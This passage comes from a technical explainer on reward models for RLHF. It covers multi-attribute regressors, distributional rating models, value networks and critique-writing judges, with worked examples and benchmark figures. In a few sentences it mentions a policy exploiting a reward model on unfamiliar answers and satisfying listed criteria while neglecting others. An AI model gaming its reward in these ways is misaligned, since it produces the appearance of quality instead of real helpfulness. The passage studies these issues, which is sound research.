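|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, long and wrong | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.80 |
| B, short and right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8.15 | 7.60 |
| C, long and right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7.10 | 7.60 |

A ranks last under any sensible weights, but the choice between B and C depends on the weights. B wins by about a point with five weights, and the two tie with three. If a developer who wanted fuller explanations changed the verbosity weight to +0.4, C would win by 10.30 to 8.15 without any change in the annotators' ratings.

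An attribute's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much answers differ on it. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have standard deviations of about 1.27, compared with 0.65 for coherence, since nearly every modern answer is coherent. Multiplying each attribute's weight by its standard deviation gives about 1.0 for correctness, 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for coherence. Helpfulness and correctness also correlate at 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other has little effect on the ranking.

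The weights came from a search for the values that best separated the better and worse answers in RewardBench, so the model's score on RewardBench is slightly inflated. The reward used in training also reflects the benchmark's standard of quality. The search can't determine how much detail users will want.

Each of the five outputs is a linear function of the same hidden state, so with fixed weights their weighted sum is too. A single scalar head whose row is the weighted sum of the five rows would therefore give identical rewards. Any benefit to the reward from using five outputs must come from training, where five targets shape the backbone more than one would. Wang and colleagues found no such benefit on a newer backbone, where a regressor trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-output version scored 92.4%. Using a single output also removes the need to choose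 weights. The main remaining reasons to rate five attributes are being able to inspect the ratings or change the weights later.

### SteerLM, Nemotron and ArmoRM

The early NVIDIA regressors were used in SteerLM, a training method that avoids the weighted sum. The regressor assigns five ratings to each answer in a large collection of conversations. The policy then learns to write an answer given the prompt and its five ratings, and after training the user specifies the ratings they want. For HelpSteer, the team had requested 4 on all five. HelpSteer2's answers were about three times as long, and requesting 2 for complexity and verbosity gave better results.

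Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, released in June 2024, used the same design with a much larger backbone. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a linear projection from the last layer's hidden states to the five HelpSteer attributes, which are combined in a weighted sum. The model led RewardBench at 92.0% after training on only about 10,000 pairs of answers. Despite the shared name, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, released later that year, is a Bradley-Terry classifier. Wang and colleagues started its training from the helpfulness regressor, reasoning that a model that can already predict helpfulness would be a better starting point than an untrained head, which has a high loss at first.

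ArmoRM, another 2024 model, replaced the fixed weights with learned ones. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes its two stages. A regressor first learns to predict the attribute ratings. Developers then freeze it and train a small gating network to choose the weights, using preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. The gating network's only input is the prompt, so it might weight correctness heavily for a question about decimals and another attribute for a poem, but it uses the same weights for every answer to the same prompt.

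ArmoRM's 569,000 training samples come from several public datasets that together cover 19 attributes. Each sample has ratings for only some of these attributes, and the loss skips the missing ratings. GPT-4 produced some of the ratings, so ArmoRM partly predicts a model's ratings rather than a person's.

Freezing the regressor prevents the second stage from correcting errors made in the first. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pragma-VL* on a reward model for answers about images, with one output for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. When they trained the outputs first, froze them and then trained a network to combine them, the combined score ranked 85.5% of pairs correctly. Training everything together, with squared error on the outputs and a Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted score, raised this to 96.3%. A model with a single output ranked 79.1% correctly. GPT-4o supplied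 the ratings and weights for both training and testing, so these figures measure how well each design reproduces GPT-4o's judgments. People's ratings are noisier, so the differences might well be smaller with human ratings.

### What ratings lose

Two annotators can agree on how answers compare and still rate them differently. Suppose a strict annotator rates answers A and B at 1 and 3, and a lenient one rates them at 2 and 4. Both prefer B by two points, so their preference labels are identical. A regressor that isn't given the annotator's identity can only treat the difference between their ratings as noise. The problem gets worse across prompts, where a good answer rated by the strict annotator and a middling one rated by the lenient annotator may both get a 3.

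Wang and colleagues had each annotator rate the two answers to a prompt one after the other and found that this gave better-calibrated scores. They also added two annotators to the usual three when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences most, was 0.465 in the first batch. Clearer guidelines, checks by reviewers and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the answers on which annotators still differed by more than 2 points. Together, these steps removed about half of all the annotations.

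Some of that rise is automatic, since discarding disagreements increases agreement. One also can't tell from the figures whether people disagreed because they used the scale differently or because they had different opinions of the answer. Only the first is an error worth removing. Agreement on complexity and coherence stayed near 0.43 even after the cleaning.

Annotators may also leave most of the scale unused. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trained a reward model to judge research questions, began with ratings from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through annotation, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5. A regressor trained on such data learns roughly what a good-or-bad classifier would.

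A five-point scale can also have too few steps to record a preference. About 27% of HelpSteer2 pairs have equal helpfulness ratings, and annotators agreed on a winner in 45.5% of those ties, so the ratings miss a preference in roughly one pair in eight. Squared error makes this slightly worse because it pulls the two predictions towards the same number. If people rated both B and C at 4 but liked B better, training would penalise the regressor for scoring B higher than C.

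The damage is probably limited. The preference guidelines reserve "slightly better" for differences in clarity, formatting or taste, with no difference in correctness, and those differences are the most likely to be lost when two answers get the same rating. A regressor can predict fractional ratings, so it can learn from other answers that replies like B tend to be rated slightly higher than replies like C. Wang and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, with helpfulness ratings a point or more apart but no overall preference, in 7.4% of all pairs.

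### Predicting a spread of ratings

Ratings of 2, 2 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 0, 3 and 4. A regressor trained with squared error gets the same target from both, although in the second case one annotator found the answer useless and another found it excellent. Several newer models predict a distribution over ratings to preserve this disagreement.

An early method added a spread to the regressor's prediction without learning it from data on how much raters disagree. Wang and colleagues needed the probability of each possible rating for a later form of SteerLM, so they placed a Beta distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1, around the prediction. They rescaled the prediction to a value r in that range and set the curve's two parameters to 24r and 24(1 − r), choosing 24 to match the training data. A prediction of 2.9 gets a standard deviation of 0.36 rating points, and no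 prediction gets more than 0.4. Because the spread depends only on the prediction, two answers with the same predicted mean always get the same spread, even if people disagree more about one of them.

A model needs more than one output to learn the spread of ratings. The simplest option is to predict a mean and a variance, but these describe a single bell curve, which can't represent a split between low and high ratings. Another option is to predict a probability for each step of the scale.

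Dorka predicts quantiles of the ratings. The 0.9 quantile is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. A model can learn to predict it from an asymmetric loss, which is 0.9 times the error when the prediction is too low and 0.1 times the error when it is too high. Predicting 2 when the rating is 4 gives a loss of 1.8, while predicting 4 when the rating is 2 gives a loss of 0.2, so the model learns to predict a value high in the range. Dorka trained a separate linear layer on a frozen backbone for each of several evenly spaced quantiles of each attribute, and used a gating network like ArmoRM's to average the quantiles across attributes.

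The averaging step loses some of the benefit of predicting distributions, because it can hide disagreement between attributes. Averaging the distributions' quantiles doesn't produce a mixture, although Dorka calls the result one. If two attributes have equal weight, and one is certain to score 0 and the other 4, a mixture has half its probability at each score. The averaged quantiles are all 2, which looks like perfect agreement that the answer is mediocre.

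Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, predict ratings with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, they add random noise to an answer's ratings, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy ratings and the backbone's hidden state. To score an answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one plausible set of ratings. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample from the distribution of ratings without assuming its shape, and the sample's mean can serve as the reward.

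The team checked the distributions against HelpSteer2-Disagreements, which keeps each annotator's ratings. In 43% of its examples, the helpfulness ratings span 2 points or more. The model's samples were closer to people's ratings than a single-number prediction was, with an average distance of 0.80 rating points compared with 1.03. The samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, so separate clusters are a weak sign that people disagree.

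The distributions improve ordinary scoring only slightly. The diffusion model averages 66.2% across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3% for ArmoRM, which trained on the same data. More than half of that lead comes from one benchmark, RMB. The diffusion model's backbone came from a Bradley-Terry model that averages 64.3% with its original scalar head. URM, which predicts only a mean and a variance, averages 66.1% on a slightly newer backbone. The distributions help more when the system can decline to choose. When Wang, He and colleagues discarded the 30% of cases in which the model's samples overlapped most, accuracy on the remaining RMB cases rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

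A language model can also express a distribution without a new head. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* scores an answer by averaging the digits 1 to 9, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each digit's token. Taking the most probable digit instead lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points, mainly because so many answers tied. The model outputs a rating like a regressor but trains on preference pairs, by maximising the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. That objective pushes chosen answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, regardless of the ratings a person would give them. To tie the digits to quality, the paper adds labels of good, normal and bad, and trains the model to keep the ratings for each label within a separate third of the scale.

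*Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for generated images, gets its distribution over scores from a larger teacher model that writes out its reasoning before scoring. A smaller student model then learns to produce the same distribution directly. Each image usually has only one human score, so the distribution's spread reflects the model's uncertainty between neighbouring scores and is not direct evidence of disagreement between people.

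That distinction matters for the main proposed use of these distributions, which is to give less reward to uncertain answers. Dorka scores an answer by the average of −e^(−λr) over its predicted ratings r, where a larger λ penalises low ratings more. With λ at 1, an answer certain to get a 2 scores −0.14, while one with equal chances of 0 and 4 has the same mean rating but scores −0.51. This steers the policy away from answers that some people would hate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a similar penalty to stop the policy from exploiting answers unlike any the reward model has seen. Human disagreement is a poor guide to which answers those are. People may agree completely about a strange answer that the reward model has no basis for scoring, and a head trained only to reproduce the spread of ratings won't necessarily predict a wider spread for it. Data cleaning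 is another difficulty, because developers remove disagreements to get a better mean, and a distributional model is supposed to learn from those disagreements.

### How a value network differs

A value network is separate from the reward model and serves a different purpose in reinforcement learning, but it also predicts a number with a linear layer and usually trains on squared error. Lambert lists it beside reward models and describes its output as a scalar regression head.

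Let s_t be the state after t tokens, meaning the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far. The value of that state is the reward the policy can expect from there on:

V(s_t) = E[ r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + … + r_T | s_t ]

Here T is the last token and r_k is the reward received at token k. In RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only at the end, though the KL penalty may accrue at earlier tokens. Without the penalty, V(s_t) is the average score of the answers the policy might write from that point.

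| | Regression reward model | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | The rating of a finished answer | The reward still to come from an unfinished one |
| Targets | Human ratings | The rewards that the policy's answers went on to receive |
| Training data | A fixed set, collected beforehand | Fresh answers from the current policy |
| Output | One score per attribute, at the last token | One number at every token |
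| During reinforcement learning | Stays fixed and supplies the reward | Keeps training and supplies a baseline |

Suppose the policy is writing answer A, and the reward model gives 4 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one. After the opening thanks, half of the possible continuations reach the right conclusion, so the value is 2.5. Then the policy writes that 11 is larger than 9. Few continuations now reach the right conclusion, so the value drops to 1.2, and the finished answer gets 1.

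PPO uses these values to compute each token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer turned out than expected. In its simplest form, the advantage is the reward received minus the value of the state before the token. The tokens that contain the mistake after the greeting have an advantage of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, while those that follow it have an advantage of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. PPO therefore discourages the mistake much more than the paragraphs built on it. A reward model can't make this distinction, since it scores the answer once, at the end.

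The value also depends on the policy that will finish the answer. If the policy improves and usually recovers from the mistake, the value of the same half-written answer goes up, but the rating a person would give to the completed answer A stays at 1. The value network therefore has to keep training on the current policy's answers, while the reward model can stay as it is. Outcome reward models, the classifiers that predict at every token whether a solution will be correct, come closest to a value network. Lambert distinguishes the two partly because outcome reward models train on fixed labels, while value networks train on the policy's own output.

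A reward model and a value network share an architecture because both turn text into a number. Both apply a linear layer to hidden states, the reward model only at the last token and the value network at every token, so developers can copy the weights of one into the other. Wang and colleagues did this for PPO, copying the reward model's weights into the value network at the start of each of two rounds of training. They give no reason, but an obvious one is that the copy is already accurate at the last token, where only the reward model's own score remains to be predicted, apart from any penalty. The copy also starts with features that separate good answers from bad ones. It hasn't been trained on unfinished answers, though, so it has to learn to predict their scores from the policy's attempts.

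The value network provides a baseline, but other methods can do this with less computation. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, can calculate a baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and compared each one's reward with the mean of the other three. If the rewards are 1, 4, 4 and 3, the first answer has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67, while the fourth has a baseline of 3 and an advantage of zero. The baseline introduces no bias because it excludes the answer's own reward.

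GRPO's group mean does nearly the same thing. Here it gives the first answer −2 before the division by the standard deviation, which is three quarters of the REINFORCE figure. Neither method has to train and store a value network, so neither is affected by errors in such a network's predictions. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why REINFORCE worked better than PPO in their experiments. However, the policy must write several answers to every prompt, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In answer A, the polite greeting is penalized as much as the claim that 11 is larger than 9.

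## Critique generators that write a judgment before scoring

A critique generator writes its evaluation before its verdict, so it can write that 9.9 equals 9.90 and then use that when scoring answer A. Writing a critique first helps much more on some tasks than on others, and it can make the verdict worse if the model hasn't learned to write critiques well.

### One judgment from prompt to number

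A critique generator starts from a prompt that contains the user's question, one or more answers, and instructions for judging them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, wrote unusually detailed instructions. The generator must first classify the question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, such as one in mathematics or coding, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes criteria suited to that question, gives each one a weight and justifies the choice. Either way, it then evaluates the answers, quoting or summarising them, and ends with the letter of the better one.

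The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes systems in which people or another language model, rather than the reward model, write the criteria. The reward model can then judge a response on each criterion separately and combine the results, or judge it once against the whole list. A policy may learn to satisfy the listed criteria while neglecting qualities the list omits.

A simpler, pointwise prompt for the running example would contain the question about 9.11, answer B, and a request to rate B's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The critique generator might write that 9.9 is the same as 9.90, that 90 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths, that B is therefore correct, and that B gives its reason in very few words. It would end with "Score: 4", and a program would extract the 4. As Wu points out, the critique can also suggest improvements to the answer, which a scalar head can't do.

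The model samples each token, so a second run on the same prompt can produce a different critique. One run might produce a critique that calls B too brief and a score of 3, while another might repeat A's comparison of 11 with 9 and give B a 1. Suppose five runs on B give scores of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 1, and five runs on A give 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1.

### From verdict to number

Parsing the written score is the simplest option because it works with any model that can follow the format. However, the scores are coarse. Picking one of B's five scores above and one of A's at random gives 25 possible combinations. B scores higher in 19, A scores higher in 2, and 4 are ties.

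A critique generator can also reach its token limit before it writes a verdict, which leaves no score to parse. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reasons about two answers, then writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking that allows no ties. Its score on JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers, fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens because some judgments ended before the verdict. Difficult pairs may account for most of the loss, since they tend to need the longest critiques.

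The probability of the verdict token gives a finer score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to write a critique of a maths solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

s(x, y, c) = p("Yes" | x, y, c)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and c the critique. On a rating scale, the equivalent is the probability-weighted average of the digits. If the model gives "1" a probability of 55% and "4" a probability of 45% after its bad critique of B, the parsed score will probably be 1, but the weighted average is 2.35.

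In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), having a judge vote eight times raised its average benchmark score by 0.6 points with parsed scores and by 1.1 with token probabilities. The advantage of token probabilities probably shrinks when the critique already makes the score clear, because nearly all the probability then goes to one token. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also uses a verifier's confidence as the reward, but trains the verifier without written rationales.

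Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, instead added a scalar head, which computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the critique:

s(x, y, c) = w · h(x, y, c) + b

The score is a continuous number that needs no parsing, and developers can train the head with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. But the hidden state also carries information about the answer itself, so the score need not depend on the critique. When Liu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt this design on a 27-billion-parameter backbone, repeated critiques of the same answer varied considerably, but the scores barely changed.

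### Averaging over several critiques

However the number is obtained, one critique gives only one sample of it. A more stable reward is the average over all the critiques the model might write, which developers estimate from K of them:

r(x, y) = E[ s(x, y, c) ] ≈ (1/K) · Σ s(x, y, c_k)

In the example, the reward is (4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 3.2 for B and (1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 1.6 for A. The gap between a single score for B and a single score for A has a standard deviation of about 1.6, as large as the average gap. Averaging the scores from five critiques per answer reduces the standard deviation to 0.7, and halving that would take 20 critiques per answer.

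Averaging removes only the random part of the error. People rated the answers 3 points apart, but the critique generator scores them 1.6 apart because it sometimes repeats A's mistake. If it repeated the mistake in one critique out of five, B's average would stay near 3.2 even after a thousand critiques. If it repeated the mistake in most critiques, voting would pick the wrong answer more often than a single critique would.

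Taking the most common score instead of the mean gives 4 for B and 1 for A, the same scores people gave. This match is a coincidence of the example, and using the most common score would make many good answers tie at 4. DeepSeek-GRM, the critique generator that Liu, Wang and colleagues built, adds up the scores, which ranks answers in the same order as averaging them. A sum of five scores from 0 to 4 can take 21 values instead of five, so ties are rarer. DeepSeek-GRM receives all the answers together, and the team shuffles them before each vote so that position doesn't favour one of them.

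The team also trained a separate classifier, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a critique leads to the right verdict. Before the vote, it discards the half of the critiques it rates lowest. If it discarded only the bad critique of B, B's average would rise from 3.2 to 3.75.

DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 across its benchmarks with one sampled critique, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. With the meta reward model choosing among the critiques, it averaged 72.0 with eight and 72.8 with 32. Most of the gain from sampling more critiques came from the first eight, and choosing among those eight raised the average more than sampling another 24 did.

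Other designs gain less from voting. The rebuilt Critique-out-Loud model improved by 0.3 points with eight votes, as one would expect if its score hardly depends on the critique. In the original experiments, averaging up to 16 critiques helped only on RewardBench's reasoning questions, by 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Even there, the gain was consistent only for solutions one or two sentences long. On longer solutions, accuracy fell after eight critiques. Each extra vote also takes the computation of another complete critique.

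### Imitating written critiques

The most direct way to train a critique generator is to teach it to predict good critiques token by token, but it is hard to find enough of them. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which trained a reward model for answers about images, started with the reasons its annotators gave. These were too concise to help much as training targets, so it used enhanced versions instead.

Ankner and colleagues used critiques by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model than the ones they were training, as a stand-in for human critiques. Training had three stages:

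1. The backbone learned to imitate the larger model's critiques.
2. It wrote its own critique of every answer in the training set, and these replaced the originals.
3. The scalar head learned to score answers from the new critiques, while the language-modelling head kept training on them so that it wouldn't lose the ability to write.

The replacement matters because, in use, the scalar head receives only the model's own critiques. Training the head on the larger model's critiques instead lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.60 points with an 8-billion-parameter backbone and by 3.03 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. A head trained on reliable critiques presumably learns to depend on them too much. The drop also suggests that the head uses the critique to some extent, even if its scores vary little from one critique to the next.

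Bad critiques can make a reward model less accurate than it would be with none. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave reward models critiques written by other language models. With a LLaMA-7B backbone, accuracy on reasoning questions was 54.5% without critiques, 43.1% with critiques by the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat and 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline without critiques was odd, since it scored only 20% on ordinary chat pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But a stronger 35-billion-parameter backbone gained 2 points on reasoning with LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques, so it may have been less affected by the bad ones.

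### Keeping critiques that reach the right verdict

Researchers can sample several critiques of an answer or pair of answers, keep those whose verdict matches the human preference label, and train the critique generator on them. This requires neither a stronger model nor human-written critiques. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes one version, called STaR, in which the model generates reasoning, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process.

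A filter that keeps only critiques with the right verdict also keeps lucky guesses, because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. Suppose that 40% of the critiques have sound reasoning and reach the right verdict, while the other 60% are guesses. The filter keeps all of the sound critiques and half of the guesses, so only 57% of the training set is sound.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model that wrote the training critiques a reference solution to each maths problem. That model could then find errors by comparison, though the team still discarded critiques with the wrong verdict. The verifier never received the reference solutions, so it had to learn to judge without them. Using reference solutions to write the critiques and training on several critiques per solution both improved the verifier's accuracy. The team suspects that several critiques keep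 the verifier from memorising the mistakes in any one of them.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to general preferences with a method called Critic-RM. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The team kept a preference pair only if the preferred answer had the higher average score. The pair in the running example would be kept, with averages of 3.2 and 1.6, but so would the critique that gave B a 1. A second step therefore refines the critiques. In one version, the same model rates them and the team keeps the best two. In the other, the model summarises them into new critiques, which should preserve the points that most of them share.

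Critic-RM uses the written scores only for this filtering. The final reward comes from a scalar head, as in Critique-out-Loud, but the training schedule is different. Critique writing improves with repeated training, but the scalar head tends to overfit after one pass through the data. The first pass therefore trains only critique writing. During the second, the weight on the critique loss falls from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on the preference loss rises. Keeping the weights constant or reversing the order worked less well.

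Liu, Wang and colleagues also filtered the data in the first stage of training DeepSeek-GRM, dropping critiques with wrong verdicts and, to avoid wasting effort, questions on which every sampled critique was right. When the model kept failing on a question, they could add the correct verdict to the prompt as a hint. Some of the resulting critiques took a shortcut to the given verdict, especially on reasoning tasks, and critiques written without hints were more useful for training.

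### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Filtering trains the model only on critiques that lead to correct verdicts, while reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of critiques that lead to wrong ones. The critique generator takes the policy's role in ordinary RLHF. It writes several critiques of the same answers, a program checks each verdict against the human label, and GRPO updates the model.

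DeepSeek-GRM gets a reward of +1 if the preferred answer has the highest score and −1 otherwise. Suppose it judges A and B together five times and produces the scores listed earlier, so the first critique gives B a 4 and A a 1, the second gives B a 4 and A a 2, and so on. B, the preferred answer, wins in the first four critiques. The fifth gives both answers a 1, and a tie counts as a failure. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. GRPO therefore gives each of the first four critiques an advantage of +0.5 and the fifth an advantage of −2, so the one failure has four times as much influence as any one success.

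Before judging, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for the question, meaning the criteria it will apply. Training shapes both principles and critiques through the same reward. Without the principles, the average benchmark score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. (These scores and those in the next paragraph use the most probable token at each step instead of sampling.)

The same experiments separate the effects of the two training stages. A version without filtered critiques or reinforcement learning scored 66.1. Filtered critiques alone raised this to 68.8, reinforcement learning alone to 68.7, and both together to 69.9. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two stages seem to teach the model many of the same things.

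RM-R1 begins with imitation instead. Chen and colleagues asked stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain why the preferred answer in each pair was better, and trained their model on about 8,700 of these explanations. Then they applied GRPO with the same rewards of +1 and −1 for the verdict. They found that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the model's full reasoning ability, while imitation alone tended to make it overfit to patterns in the explanations. A variant skips imitation and starts from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length.

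*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before it gives a reward, without any example reasoning to learn from. The model can use more computation on questions where the right reward isn't obvious. On questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning, it was more accurate on average than earlier reward models across a range of sizes.

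Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give the clearest comparison of training methods in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to choose the better of two stories.

| Training method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| STaR | 60.7 |
| Imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model | 64.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 83.2 |

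The labels came from another language model trained on Reddit votes, so the last figure measures how well the judge learned that model's preferences. Still, all the methods were given the same test, and the gap is too large to dismiss. In DeepSeek-GRM, by contrast, filtering alone did about as well as reinforcement learning alone. One possible reason is that filtered critiques can teach a model to use knowledge it already has, while predicting Reddit users' taste in stories requires learning something new.

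A change to the reward can have little effect on training. Raychev and colleagues tried to reduce position bias by giving correct verdicts an extra point if the judge's majority verdict was right whichever story came first. The bonus had practically no effect because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0.

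A reward for the verdict alone leaves the reasons unchecked, so several projects from 2026 also train on the reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) samples several critiques with the same correct verdict and checks whether each critique's reasons are valid and support the verdict. It then trains the model on pairs of better and worse critiques. The trained model beat strong critique generators on several benchmarks with two families of backbones, and its reasons also improved.

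*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares the generated critique with human critiques. In the running example, the annotator made three points: B is right, A is friendly and thorough, and A gets the comparison backwards. If a generated critique makes four points and two of them match the annotator's, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3. The score is their harmonic mean, 0.57. A critique can't get a high score by listing every conceivable point, because that lowers precision. *EnGRICH* (2026), which also uses human critiques, has a language model split each generated critique into separate claims before matching them. The model is told to keep vague praise and unsupported assertions, so that a weak critique doesn't look better than it is.

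These methods favour critiques that resemble good reasons. Whether the reasons actually produced the verdict is a separate question.

### Where written reasoning improves judging

The usual argument for writing a critique before scoring is that reasoning helps language models solve hard problems, and judging an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. Written reasoning should therefore improve judging.

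It is well established that reasoning helps with hard problems in mathematics, code and logic. A backbone's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass. Theoretical work cited in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* shows that written reasoning lets such models solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a maths word problem. A man replaces a $60 cable subscription with one streaming service at $10 and two others at $10 each with a 20% discount. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", so it prices the two discounted services at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that he saves $42. A classifier gave this solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. The generative verifier calculated the price of the two services, found the mistake and gave the solution a 0.15% chance. The team chose the example to illustrate the method,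 but the broader results agree with it. Without critiques, the generative verifier did about as well as the classifier or slightly better. With critiques, its lead on MMLU's maths questions grew with difficulty, from 0.5 points in elementary mathematics to 3.5 in abstract algebra.

The claim that judging can be as hard as solving has less direct support. It is plausible for a maths problem without a reference answer, where the judge may have to work out the answer, and RM-R1's instructions are based on that assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that training on correct solutions made their verifier better at judging, and that training on judgments made it better at solving, so the two tasks share skills. Their use of reference solutions also fits the claim, since errors were easier to find once the problem had been solved. None of this measures which task is harder. Raychev and colleagues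 found that judges larger than the policy could still be worth using, but explicitly declined to conclude that judging is harder than writing.

The argument may not need such a strong premise, because critiques can help whenever judging takes more steps than the backbone can manage in one pass, even if solving would take more. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests was sorting words alphabetically. Checking a sorted list is easier than sorting it, since one only has to compare neighbouring words and make sure that none is missing. Yet on this and another simple text task, the verifier that wrote critiques did nearly as well as a perfect judge, after training on correct critiques produced by a program.

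Judging answers to many chat questions requires predicting what people prefer as well as solving the problem. A model that can explain decimals perfectly may still misjudge whether people prefer one line or three paragraphs. A critique can help by bringing up the right criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this on the harder chat questions in RewardBench. Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself and 68.0% with principles selected because they led to the right verdict. That selection requires the correct answers, which aren't available in ordinary use, so the 68.0% indicates how much good criteria could help. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and gained nothing from writing its own.

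Comparing critique generators with models trained without critiques is the easiest way to check the conclusion that critiques improve judging. The table lists each critique generator's lead over a classifier from the same study.

| Critique generator | Classifier it was compared with | Test | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-out-Loud, 8B and 70B | Bradley-Terry | RewardBench | 4.65 and 5.84 |
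| Generative verifier | Correct-or-incorrect | Best-of-n on MMLU maths | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Critic-RM, 70B, two versions | Bradley-Terry | RewardBench | 3.2 and 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, one critique | Bradley-Terry | Average of four benchmark scores | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, 32 critiques | Bradley-Terry | Average of four benchmark scores | 2.4 |

Critique-out-Loud's lead over its baseline probably overstates the benefit of reasoning. Both learned from the 405-billion-parameter model's preferences, but Critique-out-Loud also learned from that model's critiques, which contain much more information. When Yu and colleagues trained both designs on their own preference pairs, Critique-out-Loud led by only 1.2 points. Critic-RM is a fairer test because its backbone wrote its own critiques.

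Critic-RM unexpectedly improved most on safety questions, where it beat its baseline by more than 10 points. It gained only 0.9 to 2.6 points on reasoning and got slightly worse on ordinary chat, where the baseline already scored 98.3%. Safety questions often depend on whether the policy should have refused, which takes little calculation to judge. A critique may help by making the reward model assess this explicitly, much as the principles do in DeepSeek-GRM.

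On questions with checkable answers, where critiques should help most if the argument for them is right, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8, below its Bradley-Terry baseline's 66.7. RM-R1, which solves such problems before judging the answers, does much better. Its best version scored 91.8% on the maths questions in RM-Bench, a benchmark that requires a lot of reasoning, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. Evidently, the text written before the verdict has to work through the problem to help on these questions.

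RM-R1's advantage is also specific to that kind of question. Its best version beat INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a leading scalar reward model, by 13 points on RM-Bench, but trailed it by 4.2 points on RewardBench and 0.7 on RMB. The two models had different backbones and training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Within the RM-R1 family, which offers a more informative comparison, the versions built on DeepSeek's reasoning models did better on RM-Bench at all three sizes than those built on ordinary instruction-following models. They did worse on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness across everyday situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason at length, did worse on a sample of RewardBench than a smaller model trained on filtered critiques.

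Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate on creative writing than judges that gave only a verdict, at every judge size tested, even though creative writing has no correct answer to work out. The reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning and the others by imitating labels, so the difference in training could explain the gap in accuracy. The reasoning judges' advantage also often disappeared or reversed when the judges supplied the preferences for training a policy.

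## Accuracy when the three are compared on the same data

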